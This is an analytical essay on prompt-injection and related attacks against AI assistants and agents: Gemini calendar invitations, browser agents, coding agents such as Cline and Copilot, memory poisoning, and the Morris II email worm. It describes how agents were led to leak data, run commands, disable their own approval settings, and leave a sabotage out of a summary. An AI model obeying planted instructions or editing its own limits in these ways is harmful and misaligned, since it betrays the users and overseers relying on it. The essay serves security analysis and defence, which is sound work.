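Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list gives 10 of 14, or 71 percent. The difference may be because their results table has two rows for the video attack, one for invitations and one for emails. They also did not demonstrate every scenario. They argued that the self-spreading message would work because the theft of emails had worked, and they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration for the disinformation.

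Nassi and colleagues adapted their method for rating the attacks from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each rating combines the worst kind of damage an attack could do with a "likelihood" score, which averages six factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time the attacker needs. Nearly every attack scored "very likely" because it was easy to attempt, but the score leaves out how often Gemini obeyed the planted text and how many people would want to try the attack. Opening a window counts as critical because someone might take photographs through it. To use the open window, a burglar would also need to know where the victim lives and be there at the right moment.

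The researchers' data thefts were also modest. One demonstration sent out the titles of six meetings, and another sent the subject line of an email. These were test accounts, and a real attacker could have gone after something more valuable, but both demonstrations took far less than a whole mailbox.

The home devices and the video are better evidence for the argument. A calendar invitation has no permission to start a boiler, but its sender gained that permission by steering the assistant. On Android phones, the attack also reached beyond Google's assistant, because Gemini could launch other apps, which then used their own permissions. An invitation could therefore open the Zoom video-calling app and show the user to a stranger.

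An attacker running software on the phone could have done more, such as exploring it, choosing what to steal and coming back the next day. The researchers could get Gemini to start downloading a file, but they did not get the file to run. They could not send new commands during the attack, so they had to decide the action in advance. Brodt and colleagues, who studied the Zoom attack, also found no way for the attacker to send new commands and no stage at which the attacker explored the victim's system. The planted text could work again only if Gemini happened to retrieve the same calendar entry. But an attacker would first have to get software onto the phone, while the researchers only had to send an invitation.

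Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. It added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said that it had deployed these defences to all users before the study appeared, and had checked them by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. Its statement called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's products.

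The researchers estimated that suitable defences would lower every risk to between "very low" and "medium". They assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors and perhaps months of preparation, but did not test this by attacking the improved system.

### Browser agents in 2026

A browser agent works inside a browser where its owner has already logged in to email, shops and company systems. It can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms as the owner would, so it can use every account open in the browser without anyone having granted it access to each one. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, people had downloaded Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, more than seven million times by May 2026.

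In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome start working. The Hacker News (2026), which examined the code itself, reported that the hostile extension needs permission to run scripts on the claude.ai website. It can then forge a click on a button there, and Claude's extension does not check whether a person made the click. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described the attack less exactly, as something any installed extension could do.

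The forged click could start only nine preset tasks, so the attacker could not give Claude instructions in their own words. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. By default, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in this mode. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran at once, and Manifold rated it 9.6. The Hacker News describes how the attack makes Claude read the mail, but not how the contents would reach the attacker.

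Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to a confused deputy attack. The model received a genuine preset instruction after ordinary software accepted a fake click, rather than treating planted text as an instruction. The flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user chose, and one line of code could fix it. The attacker first had to get a hostile extension onto the victim's computer. The flaw gave the attacker much less control than running code on that computer would, but it did offer a route into online accounts where the victim was already logged in.

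Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day, then closed it because an earlier report, still open "pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying problem, it said. By 14 July it had released eight more versions of the extension without changing the relevant code. It also closed a second report from Manifold, about a setting that could skip the approval step. Anthropic argued that only its own extension could use that setting, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. That is reasonable as long as no other flaw gives an outsider access to the setting.

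Other attacks did mislead the model. The firm LayerX built a web page that drew agents into a puzzle game and then sent them to collect login credentials from the user's private code repository. All six browser agents it tested complied, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The credentials were a harmless test file, but real ones would have let the attacker log in later without the agent, so one manipulated session could have led to a conventional break-in. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Three smaller companies did not reply.

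Attacks on agents can also come much closer to code execution. In March 2026 the security firm Zenity disclosed that a calendar invitation could make Perplexity's Comet browser read files on the user's computer and send them out. According to the OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), the attack could also steal passwords from 1Password, a password manager. Particle News reports that this worked only if the user had installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked. The attack exploited no flaw in 1Password itself, because the agent was using it as the user could.

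At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Zenity went further and used an invitation to take over an entire PC through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that this was possible because Comet could write files as well as read them. In this case manipulation led directly to code execution, so the difference between the two disappeared.

Zenity's results for the other products depended on what each agent could reach:

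| Product | What the researchers made the agent do |
|---|---|
| Claude's browser extension | Send phishing emails, add files to Google Drive, and log in to accounts by waiting for one-time codes to arrive by email |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Make private code repositories public, and start a small Amazon order that became an order for a games console |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | Visit a malicious website, where malware ran in the background |
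| Google Chrome with Gemini | Delete rented servers on Amazon's cloud service |

Gemini in Chrome deleted the servers, even though the researchers could not get it to touch the user's local files and struggled to make it open a malicious address. An attacker who wants to harm a company may not need control of an employee's laptop if the employee's browser is logged in to the company's cloud account.

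The firms behind most of these findings sell protection for AI systems, so they have a reason to present the worst case. Vendors fixed many of the flaws, which is evidence that they were real. But none of the demonstrations shows how often the attacks would succeed against ordinary users, or that criminals were using them.

### Central repairs

Vendors fixed most of these flaws themselves, before anyone is known to have been harmed. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so its customers did not have to do anything. With a product like MOVEit, by contrast, each organisation that ran its own server had to install the patch and stayed exposed until it did. If one company can protect every user at once, an attacker who finds a way to steer an assistant may have little time to profit from it.

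The repairs were central, but they were not especially quick:

| Flaw | Found or reported | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier email attack on Copilot, which needed a click | February 2024 | July 2024 | About five months |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | Four to five months |
| ShadowLeak in ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About two months |
| Calendar attack on Comet's local files | 22 October 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 114 days |
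| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | 21 May 2026 | Still open on 14 July 2026 | At least 54 days |

Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the time Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak was on the "very high side". Part of the delay came from having to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, then found more problems in May. Perplexity's first fix also failed, and Zenity found another way to reach the same files.

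These periods are not directly comparable with the four days between Cl0p's first known attacks on MOVEit and the first patch. Progress was responding to an active attack, while most of the AI vendors were handling confidential reports. A vulnerability harms no one while only honest researchers know about it, so the expected harm depends on how many days criminals can use it. In these cases, that number may have been zero. Nobody has yet seen how fast Microsoft or Google would respond to a large theft through an assistant, but they would probably move faster than they did here.

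The objection is weaker on whether repairs last. EchoLeak followed an earlier Copilot flaw, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), in which a planted email made Copilot gather private data and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim's researchers had a version that needed no click. Willison (2025) wrote that related attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. He blames the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta".

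STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, also rated 9.3 and not exploited. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records one more in June 2026, in nearly the same words. These entries show that people were still finding ways to get data out of Copilot a year after EchoLeak, but they are too brief to show whether planted text was involved, so they are weak evidence that the same attack had returned.

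Gruss expected the problem to continue until developers either redesigned agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data or placed mandatory controls around the agents. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, similarly distinguishes bugs, which vendors fix, from an agent's authority, which "no patch touches". After a fix, the agent can still read the same mail and use the same accounts, so the next attacker to get in gains as much as the last one.

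The history of Claude for Chrome partly supports Borah, but it also shows that a vendor can reduce what an attacker gains. Early in 2026, according to the security firm Koi, any page on Anthropic's claude.ai domains could send the extension any prompt, and a weakness in one of those pages let outside websites do the same. Anthropic patched that. In May, LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw that let another extension make Claude share a private file or summarise emails. AI Central reports that LayerX got around Anthropic's first fix within three hours. Anthropic then limited outside callers to the nine preset tasks. Manifold still found a way in, but could not supply its own instructions.

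Vendors also differ in how much they fix. Of the five companies whose products Zenity attacked for its August demonstration, only Google patched everything. The others said they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. OpenAI was already withdrawing Atlas. A vendor with central control of its product can protect all its users at once, but they depend on the vendor to decide which flaws to fix.

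## Coding agents, where planted text can end in code execution

Coding agents routinely run commands, install software, test code and edit files, usually with the permissions of the programmer who started them. With most other AI systems, an attacker has to find a way from the model to the computer, as Zenity did with Comet. A coding agent already has access to the computer, so an attacker who can steer it may not need to exploit any other flaw.

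In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on 2025 versions of two popular assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They planted 314 malicious instructions in files of coding rules, which programmers often download to guide an assistant, and then gave the assistant an ordinary task. Success rates ranged from 41 to 84 percent. The assistants searched for login keys, created user accounts and scheduled programs to run later. One assistant, told to find cloud credentials, began by searching the whole disk, then switched to the user's home folder because the first search was inefficient. An attacker therefore needs to know less about the victim's computer than someone writing malware that follows fixed steps.

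### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and answer each new issue. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of what followed, reports that any GitHub user could start this agent and that it could run shell commands.

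The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. The software pasted each issue's title straight into the model's instructions, much as the badly written shop website pastes a surname into an SQL command (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Khan tested an attack on a copy of the project. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error message and asked the model in it to install a helper package. Claude installed the package in every attempt. A package can carry a script that the installer runs automatically, so the model had no chance to inspect the commands.

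This gave an attacker code execution, but only on a temporary machine with little worth stealing. The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, and the only secret it could directly reach was the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. To get further, the attacker needed to tamper with the project's cache, where GitHub stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download them each time. The issue agent shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing tokens, which could publish the normal version of Cline as well as the test version.

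Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the warning, and Cline replied that it had revoked every old token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a false release, version 2.3.0.

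The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes because it had come from a user account rather than Cline's usual automated process. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours and about 4,000 downloads. Nobody has confirmed how many computers were involved, and the number may be lower because one person or automated system can download a package several times.

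Rizwan wrote that OpenClaw posed no security risk. Likhith called it a persistent foothold because it can run in the background with access to the terminal and the disk. Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw that let outsiders control it, but that flaw affected versions from before 29 January, and the script installed the latest one. According to The Hacker News (2026), the firm Endor Labs also judged the impact low because the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to publish, and the same token would have worked for a release that stole passwords.

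Bargury (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026) used public archives to trace the attack to an issue that an unknown account opened on 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. The attacker had copied the wording from Khan's test project, which anyone could see. Bargury could not recover the script that the planted package downloaded, so the link between this issue and the stolen token is inferred from the timing, the matching technique and signs of a poisoned cache that Khan saw in failed nightly builds. Bargury took the harmless payload and the account's history as signs that the attacker was a bug hunter and not a criminal.

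Most of the steps were ordinary security failures:

| Step | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title steers the agent | Manipulation |
| The agent may run any command while it handles strangers' text | Excessive permissions |
| The attacker replaces files in the shared cache | Known weakness in automated build systems |
| The nightly job's tokens can publish the normal version | Excessive permissions |
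| Cline takes no action on Khan's report for 39 days | Poor handling of reports |
| Cline deletes the wrong token | Mistake in managing credentials |
| Someone publishes a release with the surviving token | Use of stolen credentials |

The attacker got into Cline's project by manipulating an AI agent, then used conventional hacking techniques. A conventional flaw could also have let the attacker in. The day before, the same account had targeted a test project at the software company New Relic by hiding a command in the name of a branch, a parallel copy of the code. That attack involved no AI, since an ordinary script pasted the branch name into a command. Cline's project may have had no such script, but manipulation gave the attacker an easy way in. Rizwan concluded that giving the agent a shell was equivalent to giving one to every GitHub user.

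### From one agent to thousands of computers

Developers' computers are attractive targets because of what they give access to. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* (2026) lists source code, cloud credentials, logged-in accounts and links to the systems that deliver software to customers. An attacker who steals one developer's publishing token can reach everyone who installs that developer's work, and many programs install updates automatically.

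The Cline case changes the illustrative calculation of expected harm, which assumed that the attacker had to steer a separate agent for each victim. At Cline, the attacker had to steer one agent once, and the number of people affected then depended on how many downloaded the package. A low success rate gives less protection in such a case, because the attacker can keep opening issues until one works.

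Conventional attackers can spread malicious software in the same way. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Cursor said it affected at most 5,000 users, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). The extension sent out details of each computer and tried to open a backdoor, which failed on most machines because it needed administrator privileges. An Anthropic employee said someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it. By early November, neither company had explained how that person got the access, but nobody has reported that a manipulated model was involved. The attack reached about as many users as the false Cline release and carried a much worse payload. Thoughtworks also describes a criminal group that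 compromised developer tools, including LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, and exploited the stolen credentials within hours.

An attacker can also use an agent to get malicious code into a project without making the agent run anything. Programmers propose changes to GitHub projects through pull requests, and some maintainers ask an agent to review these and accept the good ones. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a pull request whose text imitates the record of a tool the agent has already used. The agent then accepts the change without reviewing the code. The attack worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anyone who later installs the project gets the attacker's code with it.

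Many other projects may be exposed. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 files on GitHub that set up Claude to work automatically on a project, plus 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini. It also tested eleven kinds of attack on agents from four providers, using live projects built for the purpose, and at least one serious attack worked against each provider. The worst used configuration files. An outsider's pull request can include a file of instructions for the agent, and the agent's software loads it as if the project's owner had written it, before anyone has accepted the change.

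The 34,000 projects are not necessarily all open to attack, because Isbarov and colleagues studied projects where an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval, and they changed one Gemini setting to give the agent access to secrets. They also found that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the text of an issue or pull request, so the attack on Cline is probably becoming harder to repeat in its original form. The configuration files avoid that resistance because the model receives them as trusted instructions.

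Whether an attack succeeded often depended on the software around the model. In one comparison, 14 of 69 attack routes worked in live projects. Sandboxes (restricted environments for running code), network rules or other barriers stopped the rest. AgentDojo, a widely used simulated test, missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted that 8 of the others would work. Two other simulations missed all 14. A model's score in such a test is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular project is.

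### Flaws around the model

In several well-known cases, planted text led to code execution only because the software around the model also had a flaw. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel*, a free framework for building agents, had two such flaws. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated the first with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed "Paris" to a search tool, which pasted the word into a line of code and ran the line. An attacker who could steer the model could make it pass code instead of a city name. The framework's developers had foreseen this danger and blocked a list of risky terms, but the list was incomplete. The flaw affected only agents that used a particular kind of search with its default settings.

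The second flaw was a labelling mistake. Semantic Kernel lets an agent run code in a sandbox, separate from the computer that hosts the agent. One function copied files out of the sandbox, and a programmer had labelled it as a tool the model could use. An attacker could have the model write a program inside the sandbox and copy it to the folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in. Microsoft removed the label so that the model could no longer call the function, and fixed the search flaw by allowing only a short list of safe operations. In both cases the model used its tools as designed, and Microsoft advises treating anything a model passes to a tool as if an attacker had written it.

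MS-Agent, a framework from the AI platform ModelScope, had a simpler weakness. It gives a model a tool for running shell commands and checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) warned that attackers could get past the list and run commands of their choice. The centre notified ModelScope on 15 January and had received no patch or statement by the time it published the warning on 2 March. GCVE (2026) rates the severity at only 6.5 out of 10 and lists a published demonstration but no known attacks.

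The GitHub Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 is harder to classify. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot could edit project files without asking, including the one that held its own approval settings. Planted text could make it turn off approval and then run commands. Copilot had permission to make the edit, so the error was giving an agent control over its own limits. The researcher showed that an attacker could take over the computer, and predicted that the instructions could spread like a virus because malware on an infected machine could add them to other projects. The version with invisible instructions was unreliable. Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and issued a fix in August. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 7.8 and that there was no known exploitation at release.

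The two scores look inconsistent, since both flaws let an attacker run commands and MS-Agent had no patch. The MS-Agent rating is based on only a low impact on confidentiality and integrity, even though the CERT Coordination Center warned that an attacker could change system files and steal data. Such scores are an unreliable way to compare the harm these attacks could do.

### An agent doing its job

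Other attacks need no bug of this kind. In July 2026 Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published "Friendly Fire", an attack on agents that check code for security problems. They copied *geopy*, a library for looking up geographical locations, and added a malicious program disguised as a security checker, which the library's documentation recommended running. When they asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security, the agents ran the program (AI Now Institute, 2026).

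The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate.

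The attack worked when the agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Code users had to choose such a mode in July, but Anthropic made it the default in August. Codex users may have more protection. *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026) argues that Codex's default settings, which include a sandbox, block the attack. AI Now answers the general argument for sandboxes by saying that they have flaws of their own, and it cites two in Claude Code's sandbox. But AI Now ended its demonstration once the program ran and did not try to break out of a sandbox.

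Friendly Fire is troubling because careful programmers should review a library before using it. Reading the code would have been harmless, but the agent's review caused an infection. A demonstration by Mozilla is weaker evidence against agents. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a project with no malicious code, whose set-up instructions led Claude Code to fetch and run commands from the attacker's server, giving the attacker control of the developer's machine. A person who followed the same instructions could have been caught too, so the agent mainly made an old trick faster and removed a chance for the developer to become suspicious.

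Someone has also tried this kind of attack on a real user. In October 2026 the firm Forever Security reported that a customer's Downloads folder contained a file, resembling engineering guidelines, that instructed Codex to change its settings and install a malicious package. The firm's software stopped the installation. According to anoni.net, when the firm's researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the specified program in more than 90 percent of attempts. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, which would include Downloads if the user had worked there before. The researchers did not know how the file had arrived, although a website can place a file in Downloads without the user clicking anything.

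| Case | What the planted text led the agent to do | Flaw in other software | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Install a package that ran the attacker's script | None for the first step; several afterwards | Cline removed the agent |
| GitHub Copilot | Turn off approval, then run commands | The agent could edit its own settings | Patch in August 2025 |
| Semantic Kernel, search | Pass code to a search tool | The tool ran the text it received | Patch |
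| Semantic Kernel, files | Copy a program out of the sandbox | A function was exposed by mistake | Patch |
| MS-Agent | Run a command that should have been blocked | Incomplete filter | None by 2 March 2026 |
| Friendly Fire | Run a program during a security review | None | No specific patch |
| Codex instruction file | Change settings and install a package | None | No specific patch |

### Would patches and isolation be enough?

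For Semantic Kernel, a sceptic would be largely right to say that these are software flaws and that programmers know how to fix them. The search flaw has the same structure as SQL injection, and its repair does not depend on whether the model recognises an attack. Once the file-copying function was no longer available to the model, no wording could make the model call it. But unlike Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, these patches protect only those who install them. Companies build their own agents on the framework, so each must update it and then check whether anyone broke in before the update.

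OpenAI has made a related argument that manipulation may add little to an attack. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that wrote instructions for Codex, which then added a five-minute delay to a program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. The attacker was already running code in the developer's environment, which supports OpenAI's argument, although the agent did help hide the sabotage. The same reasoning applies to the "Miasma" worm of June 2026. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026), it placed commands in the settings files of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several other programs, which run them automatically, so the worm could use AI tools to spread without having to manipulate a model.

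The argument fails for Friendly Fire and the Codex instruction file, where the agent used permitted tools as its makers intended. Forever Security said OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch. Milanov and Khlaaf do not think a better model can remove the problem. They advise against letting any agent that can run code read untrusted material. Most programmers would find that advice impossible to follow, since nearly all software includes other people's code.

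Developers can still make models harder to fool. When the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool, planted a crude instruction for agents to delete code, Claude Code detected and refused it, but some other agents did not. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with "skills", packages of instructions that users add to an agent. Openly malicious instructions never worked against strong defences, but when the researchers hid the malicious part in example code that the agent would copy as it worked, between 11.6 and 33.5 percent of attempts got through. At those rates, an attacker with one chance at one victim would probably fail, but someone who publishes a popular skill could still succeed against many of its users.

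Isolation does more to limit the damage. An agent that reviews unknown code can work on a disposable machine with no credentials, where an attacker who runs a program gains little. The agent a programmer uses all day is harder to isolate because it needs to install packages and log in to services. Liu and colleagues found that even an agent without direct access to the terminal could still write malicious code that the developer would later run.

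Cline's remedies followed the sceptic's advice. Rizwan promised that any future agent handling issues would have read-only access and no shell, and Cline replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated build. These changes would have stopped the attack even if Claude had obeyed every planted instruction, but they came too late for the token that had already leaked. Cline closed the original entry point on 9 February, and the false release appeared eight days later.

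## Attacks that leave something behind

An attacker who manipulates an AI system may keep some influence after the session ends if they can write to data that lasts. Assistants save notes about their users, mailboxes keep old messages, agents reload instruction files whenever they start, and developers train new models on web pages. In the attack on Cline, however, the lasting foothold was a stolen publishing token, which fits the objection that manipulation by itself doesn't provide one.

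### Seven stages and 36 cases

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, published in January 2026, Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks with planted text have come to resemble malware. They divide such an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access: the planted text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer forbids.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for files, tools and accounts that the attack could use.
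4. Persistence: the instructions survive the session.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other programs, agents or people.
7. Action on the objective: the theft, fraud or sabotage itself.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which stages each one covered. In their table of results, 13 covered four stages, nine covered five and none covered six. That makes 22 with four or more, though they give the total as at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. Fifteen is the number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

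| Period | Cases | Four or five stages | Some form of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 |

The rise is less alarming than it looks, because researchers and security firms built all 22 of the longer attacks as demonstrations. Brodt and colleagues name the Freysa case of November 2024 as the first real financial loss. A player in a public game talked an AI agent into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency, which was the game's stated challenge. The attack covered three stages and left nothing behind. The number of stages in an attack is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

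"Persistence" also covers very different things in this review. In nine of the 17 cases, the planted text sat in a stored email, document or invitation, as in EchoLeak and the calendar attack on Gemini, and could work again only if the assistant retrieved it. In six, it reached a saved memory or a settings file that the software loads every time, which is a much stronger foothold. One attack used a code repository. The remaining case, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, lasted only for the session, so it hardly fits the review's own definition.

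Only two of the 36 let the attacker keep sending commands through the model. In the "ZombAI" demonstration of October 2024, a web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands. In several other cases, the researchers used the model to run code and install ordinary malware, which carried out the rest of the attack. An attacker who can do that has little need for lasting control of the AI system. Lasting manipulation matters most where the attacker cannot run code, or where malware would be easier to notice.

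### False memories

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and add them to the model's input in later conversations. If an attacker's text gets a false fact saved, the model may later treat it as the user's own wish. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might send one invoice to the attacker, while an agent that saved the false instruction might also send every later one, long after the email has dropped out of its input.

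*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works. The attacker had no direct access to the assistant's memory and controlled only a document that the user asked the assistant to read. One AI model wrote a reusable template for the planted text, a second criticised the failed attempts, and the first tried again. The researchers then combined the finished template with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory.

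GPT-5.5 saved false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs in 99.8 percent of tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2 percent. For memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files, the rates were 91.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 percent for Claude. Part of the gap came from the software around the models, because GPT-5.5 resisted better when it had the memory tools and document format used with Claude or Gemini. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the more dangerous memories even in looser set-ups.

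A false memory has no effect until the system retrieves it. When the user later asked an agent for something on the same subject, a separate model that selected memories retrieved the false one at least 94 percent of the time, and the agent then acted on it in 60 to 89 percent of cases. The false memory was also retrieved for 13 to 18 percent of unrelated requests. Across all the steps, between 3 and 66 percent of attacks on agents succeeded when the subject matched, depending on the model, and at most 5 percent succeeded when it did not. The attacker therefore has to guess what the victim will ask about, which is easy for someone who wants to redirect a company's invoices but harder for someone without a specific goal.

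Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 planted the memory on each. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that real products are exposed but does not show how often such attacks succeed.

Yang and colleagues tracked the effects of planted text for longer. They tested agents with five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. In each sequence, they planted one text in the result of a tool that the agent used during the first task. In sequences that stayed within one kind of work, an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted in 8 to 21 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range became 9 to 46 percent.

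The planted text also multiplied. An agent that acted on a false memory would save a record of what it had done, and that record could repeat the instruction. This happened to some extent in all five systems, and the tuned texts spread more. Several entries with the same instruction may also make it look like one of the user's established habits.

Ordinary use made the attack much less effective. In one test, the agents had about 50 harmless conversations in memory before they encountered the planted text, and later worked on all four kinds of task. The attack succeeded in between 0 and 5 percent of later tasks, largely because the older memories competed with the false one for retrieval. This supports the sceptical view, but how much depends on what the attacker wants. With the Memora memory system, the attack succeeded in only 5 percent of later tasks, but 45 percent of the task sequences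 contained at least one success. The attack would therefore be of little use to an advertiser who wants a mention in every answer, but still useful to a thief who needs a single bank transfer.

Some earlier research deserves more doubt. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that many attacks on memory assumed the attacker already had access to the memory store or the agent, which would require the user's login. Another attack worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so a system that discards duplicates would have stopped it. Pulipaka and Yang avoid both assumptions in their experiments, but they still assume that the agent will read the attacker's material.

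Developers can tell a model not to save memories from outside documents, with mixed results. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the best-tuned set of warnings cut GPT-5.5's rate from 99.8 to 1.2 percent, but an adaptive attack raised it to 15.2 percent. The same attack raised the rate for Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, from 6.2 to 64.6 percent, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. Developers can also check each entry as the system saves it, but *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such checks work much less well against less direct attacks, such as when several entries do harm only in combination or when one lies dormant until a certain context arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that memory systems that save and retrieve more help agents more on long tasks but also give attackers more openings.

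The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant a memory. Typically, a website had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in, to provide a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any site owner add such a button.

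All 31 were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and several sold health or financial services. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The harm from each success is probably small, usually a slanted recommendation. But these companies needed no hacking skill and thought lasting influence on strangers' assistants was worth having, which is some evidence that criminals will think so too.

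### Messages that copy themselves

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next without further help from its author. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that a message could spread the same way among AI email assistants. They named it Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988.

Their assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved old messages when drafting replies. The attacker's message contained instructions to copy it into the draft, along with private details from the mailbox. When the assistant sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it and could later do the same, so the worm could remain in a mailbox and spread through the owner's ordinary correspondence.

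*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an updated version of the study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. Over 20 successive hops, the message kept copying itself and adding private data nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests used 2024 models in a simulated mail system, and nobody has observed such a worm on public email.

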